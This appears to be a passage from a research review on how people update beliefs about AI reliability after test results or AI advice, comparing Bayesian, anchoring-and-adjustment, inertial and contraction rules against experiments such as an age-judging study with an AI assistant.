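Hogarth and Einhorn also considered people who take in a whole series of items and give one judgement at the end, instead of revising their belief after each item. If the series is short and the items are simple, the person tends to treat the first item as her anchor and adjust once for the rest, which favours early evidence. If the items are complex, she is more likely to work through them one at a time, and the model predicts that late evidence dominates when the evidence is mixed, as it does when people revise after each item. In a long series, people grow less sensitive to each new item, which shifts the balance back towards early evidence.

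Anchor-and-adjustment accounts predict that the effect of the order of evidence depends on how overseers work. They predict that an overseer who monitors a model in use and revises her opinion after each incident will give extra weight to the latest one, but that if she reads a short summary of ten tests and then gives a single verdict, she will give extra weight to the results the developer put first.

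In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz tested for a recency effect with something close to that summary. They asked 297 German speakers to rate how likely each of 20 psychological hypotheses was to be true, such as the claim that hungry people are more cooperative than full ones. Participants then saw the outcomes of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 invented studies in a row along an arrow, with the most recent at the right-hand end. A green tick marked each study that had found the effect, and a red cross marked each that hadn't. Participants then rated the hypothesis again. The experiment didn't involve AI, and participants rated only the hypotheses, not the researchers who had supposedly run the studies.

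The last study was positive for half of the hypotheses and negative for the rest. Schreiner and colleagues found a very small recency effect. After allowing for the overall proportion of positive studies, a positive last study left beliefs 1.65 percentage points higher than a negative one did (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 2.47).

The result doesn't fit the model neatly. Hogarth and Einhorn expected early evidence to dominate when the evidence is simple, the series is short, and people give one rating at the end. This experiment met all three conditions, since participants saw a short series of ticks and crosses and gave a single rating afterward. They may have read along the arrow and revised their beliefs as they went. They may also have reasoned that the newest study built on the earlier ones, which Schreiner and colleagues call a sensible heuristic. The experiment can't distinguish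 these explanations. It also didn't vary the first outcome independently, so it gives no estimate of a primacy effect. Schreiner and colleagues suggest that showing the studies one by one might strengthen the influence of the last.

Schreiner and colleagues used an equation that is itself a form of anchoring and adjustment. It starts with the prior belief, adds a weight times the gap between the proportion of positive studies and that belief, and then adds the effect of the last study. The weight on the evidence was 0.63 when the other predictors were at zero. It was 0.31 lower for people who rated their expertise on the topic at the top of the scale than for those who rated it at the bottom, even though the participants were novices and nobody had studied the hypotheses. The weight rose by about 0.01 with each additional study and was higher among people who trusted psychological science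 more. In a follow-up analysis, people gave the most weight to evidence at a moderate distance from their prior and less to evidence very near or very far from it. The researchers could not tell whether any of these weights was too high or too low, because the hypotheses had no known answers.

Researchers may also have trouble saying whether the belief-adjustment model predicted an order effect. The model makes sharp predictions only when they have independent grounds for saying which of the two modes of reading the evidence people used, and whether people revised at every step or at the end. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers whether the model could explain choices in a task where people decided how far to inflate a balloon. Participants could have used either mode, and they could have switched between the two ways of revising. Sarnoff,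 an economist, reports experimental data indicating that participants process signals in aggregate, even though many real problems reveal signals gradually.

### Rules for messages from an opaque source

Two newer rules also start from the prior, but they use the content of the message instead of the strength of the evidence. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) treats a message as the set of beliefs it permits. For example, an assessment that puts the chance that a model is safe at between 60% and 80% permits every belief in that range and excludes the rest. The person doesn't need to know how the assessor arrived at the range.

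Write μ for the prior, I for the set of permitted beliefs and μ_I for the posterior. Inertial updating selects the permitted belief that is closest to the prior:

μ_I = the belief π in I with the smallest distance d(π, μ)

A reviewer at 90% would move to 80%, the nearest edge of the range. A colleague at 70% would stay put, because the message already permits her belief. The rule assumes that the person fully trusts the source. For a source that she trusts only in part, Dominiak and colleagues propose a weighted version:

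μ_I = w × μ + (1 − w) × (the closest belief in I)

With w at 0.5, the reviewer would stop halfway, at 85%. The weight w, which is the same for every message, measures how strongly she holds to her prior, and 1 − w measures her trust in the source.

Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed the other rule, the contraction rule, in 2024. In Dominiak and colleagues' statement of it, each message comes with one representative belief, π_I, and its own weight:

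μ_I = w(I) × μ + (1 − w(I)) × π_I

The representative belief must be consistent with the message, but it doesn't depend on the person's prior. Suppose the message is "between 60% and 80%", the representative belief is 70%, and the weight is 0.5. A reviewer at 90% would move to 80%. A colleague at 76% would move to 73%, even though her belief was already consistent with the message. Under weighted inertial updating, she would stay at 76%. A message that agrees with someone's belief can therefore distinguish the two rules. According to Dominiak and colleagues, the most direct evidence on how people respond to such messages comes from Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs.

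When the only possibilities are safe and unsafe, any reasonable measure of distance gives the same answer, but the choice of measure matters when there are more. Suppose the reviewer gives 90% to "safe", 8% to "minor flaws" and 2% to "serious flaws", and then accepts a report that the chance of "safe" is exactly 80%. If she measures distance in one of the ways that Dominiak and colleagues call Bayesian, she keeps the 4 to 1 ratio between minor and serious flaws and ends with 16% and 4%. If she uses ordinary straight-line distance, she adds 5 percentage points to each and ends with 13% and 7%. Straight-line distance therefore makes her estimate of serious flaws nearly twice as high, even though the report contained nothing about serious flaws.

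Even people who use Bayesian distances can disagree. In one of Dominiak and colleagues' examples, two policymakers share a prior, and a scientific panel tells them that one of two probability distributions is the true one. Each adopts the distribution closer to the prior, but they measure closeness differently, so they choose different distributions even if both trust the panel.

These rules resemble anchoring and adjustment because a person starts from her prior and moves some or all of the way towards a belief that fits the message. Grouping them this way is an interpretation, since Dominiak and colleagues derive the rules from axioms about how she chooses between bets before and after a message, not from a theory of how she thinks. They also show that inertial updating with a Bayesian distance reproduces Bayes' rule exactly when the test-generating process is known and the message is translated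 into a suitable set.

With test results, the main difficulty is deciding which probabilities of safety a result permits. An assessor's range states how likely the model is to be safe, but a bare pass has to be interpreted. If the reviewer reads a pass as "more likely safe than not", inertial updating leaves her at 90%. If she reads it as "at least 95% safe", she moves to 95%. She no longer needs a likelihood ratio, but she does need an interpretation, and an opaque test gives her little help with either.

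Under this rule, agreement between sources also doesn't count as evidence. If a reviewer is 90% confident that a model is safe and ten independent laboratories each report that it is "more likely safe than not", the reviewer stays at 90%, though ten such reports would ordinarily be a reason for more confidence. Dominiak and colleagues assume that people respond only to the content of a message and don't try to infer how its source works. This assumption simplifies the theory, but a careful overseer would probably want to make that inference.

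### What an order effect can reveal

Recency does not prove anchoring, even though the belief-adjustment model predicts a large order effect for mixed evidence and Bayes' rule predicts none. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows that a weighted form of Bayes' rule also predicts recency if the person gives too little weight to her prior. After the first result, her new prior includes that result, so she underweights it along with everything else she knew. If she gives the wrong weight only to the evidence, there is no order effect.

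The table applies several rules to a person who starts at 50% and receives one good and one bad result. For the Bayesian rules, the likelihood ratios are 3 and one third. The quasi-Bayesian row uses the weights that Kovach and colleagues estimated, without the pull towards one answer. The belief-adjustment row uses strengths of 0.5 and full sensitivity. For the inertial rules, the messages are "at least 75%" and "at most 25%", and the contraction rule uses 75% and 25% as its representative beliefs. Dominiak and colleagues define their rule for a single message, so applying it twice goes beyond their definition.

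| Rule | Good, then bad | Bad, then good |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 50% |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 47% | 53% |
| Belief-adjustment, evaluation mode | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Inertial updating | 25% | 75% |
| Weighted inertial updating, w = 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| Contraction rule, w = 0.5 | 44% | 56% |

Every rule here except Bayes' gives more weight to the later result, so the direction of an order effect is little help in identifying which rule someone follows. The size of the effect helps more, but researchers can adjust each rule's weight or sensitivity to fit it. Varying the prior is more informative. Someone who starts at 99% trust should lose little of it after one failure if she is roughly Bayesian, but about half if the belief-adjustment model is right. This assumes that she takes the failure as seriously as others do.

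### Can stopping short be sensible?

Anchoring is often called a bias because people usually adjust too little. Some cognitive scientists reply that stopping the adjustment early can be an efficient way to approximate Bayesian inference when thinking takes time. They call this resource-rational, meaning it makes the best use of limited mental resources. In their model of how people estimate numbers, a person starts at an anchor and takes small, partly random steps that tend towards more plausible answers. Each step reduces the error from a poor anchor by a roughly constant proportion, so early steps reduce it much more than later ones.

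Suppose that the correct posterior after a failure is 39%, that the reviewer starts at 90%, and, for simplicity, that each step of adjustment closes half of the remaining gap. The first step removes about 26 points of error, the second 13, the third 6 and the fourth 3. If the effort of a step is as bad for her as 5 points of error, she should stop after the third, at about 45%. If it is as bad as 10 points, she should stop after the second, at about 52%. An observer would say in either case that she had adjusted too little, but she stopped because another step would have taken more effort than the gain in accuracy was worth to her.

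Moving only part of the way can also help for a reason that has nothing to do with effort. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study a person who calculates the Bayesian posterior and then goes only part of the distance towards it:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

The fraction γ may change with the number of observations. If it were 0.5, a failure that should take the reviewer from 90% to 39% would take her only to 65%. Bervoets and colleagues analyze beliefs about which of several processes generated the data, and argue that this sort of caution in revising may help when possibly none of the candidates is exactly right. An overseer whose theories of a test are all somewhat wrong is in a similar position, though their argument concerns an endless series of observations and she may have only a handful.

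A researcher could distinguish efficient adjustment from a fixed habit by varying the consequences of errors and the time available. If people stop adjusting because further thought isn't worth the effort, they should move closer to the Bayesian answer and show smaller order effects when errors matter more or when they have more time. If they give the prior a fixed weight, neither change should make a difference. Researchers could also vary the strength of the evidence to test a third possibility, that people have only a rough idea of how strong it is and treat every result as about average. Such people would overreact to weak results and underreact to strong ones, whereas people who always stop partway would underreact to both.

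These experiments need a known test-generating process, because without one there is no single correct posterior to compare people's estimates with. For the same reason, the efficiency defence is weaker when overseers don't know how a test works. A reviewer who stops adjusting at 45% when the correct answer is 39% has made a small error that may be worth making to save effort. If the correct answer could be anywhere from 39% to 90%, she can't work out where to stop by thinking longer about the same result, and she would do better to spend the time finding out how the test works.

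## Which account fits people who cannot see how a message was produced?

The rules for revising a belief differ most when someone is nearly certain of something and then hears the opposite from a source whose workings she can't see. Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs produced thousands of such cases. In each of its 160 rounds, participants stated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, read the AI Assistant's verdict (either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. The researchers discarded the few rounds that ran past a 60-second limit, which left 60,252 pairs of before-and-after beliefs about the age of the person pictured, not about the AI.

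The assistant's verdicts came from a real image model that estimates ages. The model judged 76% of the photographs correctly, while the participants' own first answers fell on the correct side of 50% for 62% of them. Participants earned $6 for finishing and had a chance of another $6. For the bonus, the researchers picked one round at random, then either the first or the second belief from that round, and applied a payment rule under which people do best by reporting their true beliefs.

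The researchers told 189 participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time, that this was better than most humans but worse than the very best, that it used only the photograph, and that a university team in Zurich had developed its algorithms. This group also saw the AI's error rates next to every verdict.

### What people did

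In 78.6% of the pairs, the second belief was identical to the first, and 32 people never moved the slider after a verdict. Participants moved against the AI's verdict in only about 2% of pairs.

How far people moved on average depended on what they had believed before. Those who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 shifted by less than one percentage point when the AI agreed. Those who put the chance at 10% or less and then read "More likely Over 21" rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who put it at 90% or more and then read "More likely Under 21" fell from an average of 97.6% to 77.6%. People who disagreed with the AI but were close to 50% moved by about 8 points.

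Bayes' rule implies nearly the reverse. A given likelihood ratio should move a middling belief a long way and a near-certain one very little.

Agreement had little effect even on people who had plenty of room to become surer. Kovach and colleagues fitted a curve with a flat stretch and found that "Over 21" verdicts had no detectable average effect when the prior was above 62%, nor did "Under 21" verdicts when it was below 31%. This is better evidence against Bayes' rule than the lack of movement near 100%, where a Bayesian would hardly move either. Under Bayes' rule, someone at 70% who hears "Over 21" from this AI should go to about 87%, but on the fitted curve she stays at 70%.

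The same pattern held for hard and easy photographs, for early and late rounds, and for people who answered quickly or slowly. However, some of the tests behind this claim are weak. The researchers checked four properties, and someone who never moved the slider would satisfy three of them: beliefs don't move against the verdict, higher priors don't lead to lower posteriors, and contradiction doesn't reduce movement. The fourth, a flat stretch for both verdicts, is more demanding, and only 46.7% of individual participants had one.

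### What each rule predicts

Suppose someone thinks there is a 2.5% chance that a person is over 21, then reads the AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21". The AI gave this verdict for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 2.75. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds of 1 to 39 by 2.75, which gives a probability of about 7%. The quasi-Bayesian formula, with the weights that Kovach and colleagues estimated, gives 10%.

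Weighted inertial updating treats the verdict as a statement that the chance is at least 50%. The best-fitting weight on the prior is 0.44, so she moves 56% of the way from 2.5% to 50% and ends at 29%. Under the contraction rule, the best-fitting representative belief for "Over 21" is 85% and the weight on the prior is 0.70, so she moves 30% of the way from 2.5% to 85% and ends at 27%. Both results are close to the 32% that people reported.

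The researchers also fitted a looser version of weighted inertial updating, which they call subjective. It estimates from the data how people read the two verdicts. The estimates were "at least 68%" for "Over 21" and "at most 41%" for "Under 21", with a weight of 0.59 on the prior. The table gives each rule's prediction for four cases. The first row shows the average that participants reported, taking 45% as the typical prior for those whose priors were between 40% and 50%.

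| | 2.5%, told "Over" | 45%, told "Over" | 97.6%, told "Over" | 97.6%, told "Under" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average | 32% | about 53% | about 98% | 78% |
| Bayes' rule | 7% | 69% | 99% | 91% |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 10% | 62% | 97% | 91% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 94% | 78% |
| Weighted inertial | 29% | 48% | 98% | 71% |
| Subjective inertial | 29% | 54% | 98% | 74% |

The two Bayesian rules miss by more than 20 points in the first column and by 13 in the last. They also predict too much movement from the middle. None of the other rules is right everywhere. The contraction rule pulls people who already agree with the AI back towards 85%, but hardly anyone moved that way. Basic weighted inertial updating applies one weight to both verdicts, so it can't reproduce the gap between "Over 21", which moved doubters by 29 points, and "Under 21", which moved them by only 20. It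 also predicts too little movement for people near the middle.

### How well the rules fit

To compare the rules, Kovach and colleagues estimated each one on 70% of the data and used it to predict the remaining 30%, repeating this with 100 random splits. In every split, weighted inertial updating and the contraction rule predicted better than the quasi-Bayesian formula, and the subjective inertial rule predicted better than all three.

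They also report each rule's completeness. A rule scores 0% if it predicts only as well as assuming that nobody ever changes a belief, and 100% if it predicts as well as any rule could from the prior and the verdict alone.

completeness = (error of "nobody moves" − error of the rule) / (error of "nobody moves" − smallest possible error)

A rule can score well on this measure just because it is flexible enough to fit anything, so the researchers also measured each rule's restrictiveness. They generated random patterns of updating that met some basic conditions, such as movement in the direction of the verdict, and checked how badly each rule fitted them. A rule that fits every pattern scores 0%, and one that fits them no better than assuming nobody moves scores 100%. High completeness is more impressive in a rule with high restrictiveness, because that rule could easily have failed to fit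 the real data.

| Rule | Parameters to estimate | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Bayesian | 3 | 42.0% | 3.7% |
| Contraction rule | 4 | 90.9% | 2.3% |
| Weighted inertial | 1 | 91.4% | 56.5% |
| Subjective inertial | 3 | 95.3% | 7.9% |

Weighted inertial updating does best in this comparison. It has one adjustable number and captures about as much as the contraction rule does with four. The restrictiveness scores in the table assume that people with higher priors also end with higher posteriors. Weighted inertial updating still does best without that assumption, though the scores are closer together, at 43.2% for weighted inertial updating and between 24% and 32% for the rest.

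Completeness makes the differences between the rules look larger than they are in percentage points. The quasi-Bayesian formula typically misses a participant's second belief by about 20 points, and the subjective inertial rule misses it by about 18. Even the best possible rule would miss by about 18, because people who start from the same prior and see the same verdict respond so differently. Plain Bayes' rule, with the AI's true error rates and no adjustable weights, misses by about 23 points. The published figures imply that assuming every participant ignores the AI would miss by about 21, which is better than Bayes' rule.

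Two of the three researchers, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, are among the inventors of inertial updating, so they had a stake in the result. They limited their ability to influence it by registering the test of the quasi-Bayesian rule against the inertial rule before they collected any data, but they added the contraction rule, the four properties and the completeness comparison later.

### Do the averages describe anyone?

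The results are less decisive for individuals than for the pooled data. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the rules to each person separately, the quasi-Bayesian formula predicted best for 37.7% of participants, the contraction rule for 34.5%, and basic weighted inertial updating, which did best on the pooled data, for 27.9%. That last rule has only one parameter, which puts it at a disadvantage, but it also fitted the median participant slightly worse than the quasi-Bayesian formula did.

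In a direct comparison, the subjective version fit 62.3% of participants better than the quasi-Bayesian formula did. A statistical model that accounts for uncertainty about each person's type estimated that 32.5% of people (95% confidence interval, 27% to 38%) are closer to quasi-Bayesian than to inertial updaters. The 32 people who never updated should probably count for neither side, because each of these rules can reproduce their behavior by putting all the weight on the prior.

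It is also unclear whether individual participants moved part of the way or only their average did. Participants changed their answer in 21.4% of rounds, and the average change across all rounds was 7.8 points, so the changes they did make averaged about 36 points, which is too far to call a small adjustment. Suppose a third of the people at 2.5% jump to 90% when the AI contradicts them, and the rest stay where they are. The average posterior would be 32%, almost exactly what the researchers observed, without anyone moving part of the way.

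The share of answers on the correct side of 50% rose from 61.8% before the verdict to 66.2% after it, so some answers must have reached or crossed the midpoint. Under basic weighted inertial updating, a person who gives her prior any weight always stops short of 50%. The subjective version allows some crossing, which may partly explain why it fits better.

Research on self-diagnosis also hints at switching. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports that people using AI to identify an illness became more confident when it agreed with them. When it disagreed, they readily changed their diagnosis but became hardly less confident. This seems to contradict the experiment with faces, where disagreement had the larger effect. But if the second confidence rating referred to the new diagnosis, someone who was 80% confident in one illness and then 80% confident in another would show no loss of confidence,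 even though she had largely stopped believing in the first. The effect of agreement is harder to reconcile, since agreement raised confidence in the diagnosis study but barely moved the slider in the faces experiment.

The difference between adjusting and switching matters in practice for overseers. If average trust on a panel of reviewers drops from 90% to 68% after a failed test, every member may be a little more worried, or a quarter of them may have lost almost all trust in the model while the rest kept theirs. Only the reviewers' individual answers would show which happened.

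### Were the near-certain beliefs real?

The case against the Bayesian rules depends heavily on people who answered 2.5%, and there are reasons to doubt that they meant it. The median participant took four seconds to state a first belief, and the most common range for that belief was 96% to 100%, the top of the slider.

However, simple rounding can't explain the result. A Bayesian facing this AI would have to start at about 15% to finish at 31.8%. Someone who really believed 5% and rounded it down to zero would finish at only 13%.

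Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation. A standard way to score probabilities is to square the difference between each one and the truth, counted as 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The median participant's first beliefs scored 0.267. More than half of the participants would therefore have scored better by leaving the slider in the middle for all 160 photographs, and they were often nearly certain without justification.

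A large move after a contradiction looks fairly sensible, because the AI's disagreement may have prompted participants to look at the face again and realise that they had been too sure. Kovach and colleagues mention this reassessment as one possible cause, along with the pull of surprising information on people's attention. They also calculate that following the AI would have been most valuable when it contradicted the participant. A person who first drops a hasty prior and then applies Bayes' rule to a better one could produce the same numbers as an inertial updater. The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing a verdict in between, so it can't show how much of the movement came from the second look alone.

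This limits how far the result applies to overseers. A reviewer's 90% estimate rests on documents and on experience with the previous version, and she has probably spent more than four seconds on it. A contradicting test result would give her less reason than these participants had to think she had answered carelessly, so she might revise a strong prior less than they did.

### Did the Bayesian account get a fair hearing?

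The main version of the quasi-Bayesian formula treats the AI's verdict as independent of what the participant saw, which isn't quite true. If it were, participants and the AI would have been on the same side of 50% for about 56% of the photographs, given how often each was right. They agreed on 62.5%, so they probably responded to some of the same cues or found the same faces hard.

Kovach and colleagues therefore tried more flexible versions of the quasi-Bayesian formula. One allows for dependence between the person and the AI, and another mixes the formula's prediction with the prior, as the inertial rules do. The best of these closed less than a fifth of the gap between the original formula and the subjective inertial rule. A version that let the probability of each verdict differ between photographs would fit almost any data. The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that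 people apply a fixed, possibly distorted, likelihood ratio to every verdict, but it can't rule out that they are Bayesians with a more complicated theory of the AI.

Joint inference, one such theory, predicts that a participant who is certain about a face and hears the opposite from the AI should trust it less in later rounds. The raw data roughly fit this prediction. After people held on to a near-certain belief against the AI, they changed their answer in only 10.7% of the next rounds, compared with 22% otherwise. But people who rarely change their answers also hold on to such beliefs more often. When the researchers compared each person's rounds with that same person's other rounds and adjusted for the prior and verdict in the next round, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point and was no longer statistically significant.

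The absence of change over the session is not good evidence that people respond only to the content of a message, although Dominiak and colleagues take it as support for that assumption in their October 2026 discussion of the experiment. The researchers never told participants anyone's true age, so after a disagreement a participant couldn't find out whether she or the AI had been wrong. Even someone keen to learn about the AI might therefore have ended the session with much the same opinion of it. Overseers do sometimes find out that a model was wrong, for example when one that passed its tests causes an incident. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) comes closer to their position because it analyses data from people who saw whether an AI had been right and then stated a belief about the AI itself.

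The lack of feedback may also have encouraged people to leave the slider alone. The pop-up reminded them every time that they didn't have to change their answer, and leaving it took the least effort. But they typically paused for about two seconds before resubmitting a near-certain belief that the AI had confirmed, so they probably weren't clicking through without reading. It is hard to say how much of the 78.6% reflects a considered decision.

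### Does it help to know how accurate the source is?

Telling people the AI's error rates did not bring them closer to Bayes' rule, as it should have if opacity were what keeps them from using it. Both the informed and uninformed groups left 78.6% of their beliefs unchanged, and the curves relating posteriors to priors look almost the same. The quasi-Bayesian share was 34.9% in the informed group and 30.0% in the uninformed group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

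But we can't conclude that accuracy figures are useless without checking whether they changed what people thought of the AI. In the survey at the end, participants who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed on average that it was right 67.0% of the time. Those who had read that it was right about 76% of the time guessed 68.2%. The information raised their estimate of how often an "Over 21" verdict was correct by about 6 points, but it hardly changed their estimate of the AI's overall accuracy. Either they had forgotten the figure, or they didn't believe it after seeing the AI disagree with them so often.

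Participants who thought the AI was more accurate did give it more weight: each extra percentage point of believed accuracy went with about a third of a point more weight. At that rate, a 1.2-point difference in believed accuracy between the groups would change the weight by less than half a point, far too little to detect with 377 people. So the treatment is evidence that a stated accuracy figure may fail to change people's opinion of a source, but much weaker evidence about what happens when their opinion does change. The link between opinion and weight is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who had followed the AI a lot might have rated it highly to justify this to themselves.

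Other experiments suggest that accuracy information can matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several in which people relied more on a system after researchers told them it was more accurate or they saw this for themselves. Those experiments measured reliance, while Kovach and colleagues measured beliefs about the subject of the advice, so the results don't directly conflict.

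It is also unclear what the informed group read. According to the paper's text, the pop-up gave the AI's rate of correct verdicts for people over and under 21, such as 83% for those over 21. A screenshot in the appendix shows the reverse probability: when the AI's verdict is "Over 21", the person is over 21 73% of the time. Both figures are correct for this AI. Bayes' rule needs the first, but participants could take the second as a ready-made answer, and someone who moves partway towards 73% is following something very like the contraction rule.

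If overseers respond only to the content of a message, they could make serious errors. Suppose the reviewer with 90% trust reads a failure as "more likely unsafe than safe" and gives her prior the weight of 0.44 that Kovach and colleagues estimated. Her trust drops to 68% whichever test produced the failure. It should drop to 39% if the test is the sharp one described earlier, and stay at 90% if it is the blunt one. She therefore underreacts to the good test and overreacts to the worthless one, and telling her the error rates would help only if she used them.

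### Would people treat a human source differently?

Participants in the experiment with faces knew that the verdicts came from an AI. They might have changed their answers more, or less, for a human whose methods were just as hidden. Real human advice and real AI advice would differ in content as well as source, so in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) gave everyone the same advice and changed only whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

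The researchers recruited more than 1,100 people online. In the main experiments, participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice marked with an icon of either a person or a computer, and answered again. The advice was really the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random changes. Everyone read that the source was 80% accurate, but nobody learned whether a given piece of advice was right. As in the experiment with faces, the researchers measured beliefs about the task rather than the adviser, except for a survey question on whether AI or the average person would do better.

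The label affected how often people changed their answer.

| Task | Changed answer, human label | Changed answer, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The differences match what people thought each source was good at. Most participants expected AI to do better than the average person on the first three tasks and worse on sarcasm. Among those who changed their answer, the label didn't significantly affect how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which a person first decides whether to use the advice, then how much to use it. The person's opinion of the source matters mainly in the first stage. That fits the experiment with faces, where most people ignored any given verdict and those who didn't moved a long way.

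Kovach and colleagues reanalysed these data by plotting posteriors against priors for each label, and found similar curves. They call this suggestive evidence that people may not update differently for humans and AI. But this kind of plot would probably hide an effect as small as the one Vodrahalli and colleagues found. If the label makes 6% more people change their answer, and each of them moves by 30 points, the average moves by less than 2 points. Combining the tasks would shrink the difference further, since the effect for sarcasm ran in the opposite direction. The label seems to have a small effect, in whichever direction people's expectations point.

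The label may matter less to experts. When Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions, the doctors changed their answers 29.7% of the time after advice labeled as AI and 29.8% of the time after advice labeled as human. The sample is small, and the researchers note that doctors normally get human advice from colleagues they know.

Labels can also change how good people think advice is. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated the overall quality of the same AI-written advice nearly half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. These ratings don't show whether the advice changed anyone's beliefs.

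Only one of these comparisons measured what people expected of the source itself. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed participants 24 track records, each listing eight outcomes as successes or failures, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Three groups saw the same records, but one group believed they were an AI model's predictions of share prices, another believed they were a human's predictions, and the third believed they were rolls of a die that had to beat a fixed but unknown number. The analysis covers 810 people.

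Each mostly successful record had a mirror image, with successes and failures swapped. People counted on another success more often after the mostly successful record than after its mirror image, by 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The difference was clearly smaller for dice than for the other two, but it is doubtful whether humans and AI differed from each other. The gap between them wasn't significant in a simple comparison of the groups, but it was highly significant in a regression. The regression probably overstates the certainty, because it allows participants to differ in general optimism but not in how strongly they react to a track record.

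People may also have had the order backwards, giving the least weight to the dice record, which arguably deserved the most. They apparently expected skill to last and dice rolls to even out. But the number that a die had to beat stayed the same throughout each record, so six successes in eight rolls are good evidence that the number was low and that the next roll will succeed too. Six correct guesses in eight about share prices could easily be luck, because share prices are notoriously hard to predict.

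## How do people revise their trust as they watch an AI succeed and fail?

Herold and colleagues showed participants each complete track record and asked for one answer about it. People who use an AI, however, see its successes and failures one at a time and can change their minds after each one. Several experiments have tracked these changes by asking participants how much they trust the AI itself, often after every result.

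### A benchmark for trust built on experience

The reviewer's question has had two possible answers so far, safe or unsafe. Someone watching an AI at work usually wants to know how often it gets things right, which could be any number from 0% to 100%. The standard Bayesian treatment of this question is the Beta-Bernoulli model. It needs her current trust, meaning the probability that the AI's next answer will be right, and a strength S, which is the number of past observations that this trust is worth:

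new trust = (S × old trust + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

If an overseer's trust in an assistant is 0.80 and has the weight of ten observations, it is as if she had already seen eight successes and two failures. One more failure makes that eight successes in eleven, so her trust falls to about 0.73. If she revised it by only half as much, it would fall to about 0.76. If her initial trust had the weight of a hundred observations, a full revision after the same failure would lower it only to about 0.79.

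For a single result, the same rule can be written another way, with the result counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

new trust = old trust + (result − old trust) / (S + 1)

In this form it looks just like anchoring and adjustment. It is Bayesian because S grows by one each time, so each result has a little less weight than the one before. Over ten results, someone who always moves by the same fraction of the gap would be hard to tell from a Bayesian. After a thousand, the Bayesian would barely react to a failure, while the other person would still move by the same fraction.

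### Half the Bayesian rate

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this benchmark. The researchers recruited 240 US adults to work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in an order that varied between people, for a total of 7,200 rounds.

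In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The formula requires a value of S for each person, so before each task the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to drop to 73% after a wrong answer has an S of 10.

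On average, participants updated in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. The estimate was 0.52 when the researchers kept only the most coherent answers to the hypothetical questions, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when they used looser rules for which answers to keep.

The size of this shortfall is less certain than its direction. The benchmark came from participants' own forecasts, so "half the Bayesian rate" largely means that they moved half as far as they had said they would. They may have neglected the evidence or overestimated how easily one result would sway them. Two slider answers are also a noisy way to measure S, and noise in a benchmark usually makes people look less responsive to it than they are. When the researchers replaced unusable answers with fixed values of 5, 10 or 20, the result hardly changed, but most of the data still relied on the forecasts.

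The experiment also measured reliance, which trust clearly influenced but did not fully determine. With the task and round held constant, a 10-point increase in trust was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. Participants who were more confident in their own ability let the AI answer less often, even when they trusted it just as much.

### Most reports didn't change at all

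As with the faces, this average could come from everyone changing their beliefs slightly or from a mixture of large changes and no change. The same three researchers later reanalyzed their data to find out which, and report in *The Belief Update Gate* that 67.3% of stated beliefs did not change at all after a result. The slope against the Bayesian benchmark was 0.49 across all usable reports and 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08) among the reports that changed.

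The figure doesn't support the conclusion that people are Bayesians whenever they update, and the researchers warn against reading it that way. Someone who sees ten results, ignores seven and responds to the other three exactly as the formula prescribes has a slope of 1 among her changed reports, even though she ignored most of the evidence. If a Bayesian had only skipped some reports, her next change to the slider would also reflect the results from those rounds.

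Analyzing only the reports that changed can also make small adjustments look large. Suppose the benchmark calls for a two-point increase after each of five successes, and a participant's belief rises by one point each time, but she only reports multiples of five. Her slider stays still for four rounds and then jumps by five. Her belief has risen half as much as it should over the five rounds, but the one report that changed rose by two and a half times the benchmark's increase for that round. A slope near 1 among changed reports can therefore come from people whose beliefs move at quite a different rate from the benchmark.

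A more direct test compares how well different rules predict each person's ten reports on a task. Plain Bayesian updating was the best predictor for only 6 of 656 such series, while the rule that the person never changes their answer was best for 233. Neither rule has adjustable numbers, so that comparison is fair. A rule with separate rates of adjustment for good and bad news was best for 171. These counts are rough because ten reports are too few to identify a rule reliably. When the researchers generated artificial data from the two-rate rule, their method picked the right rule only 40% of the time.

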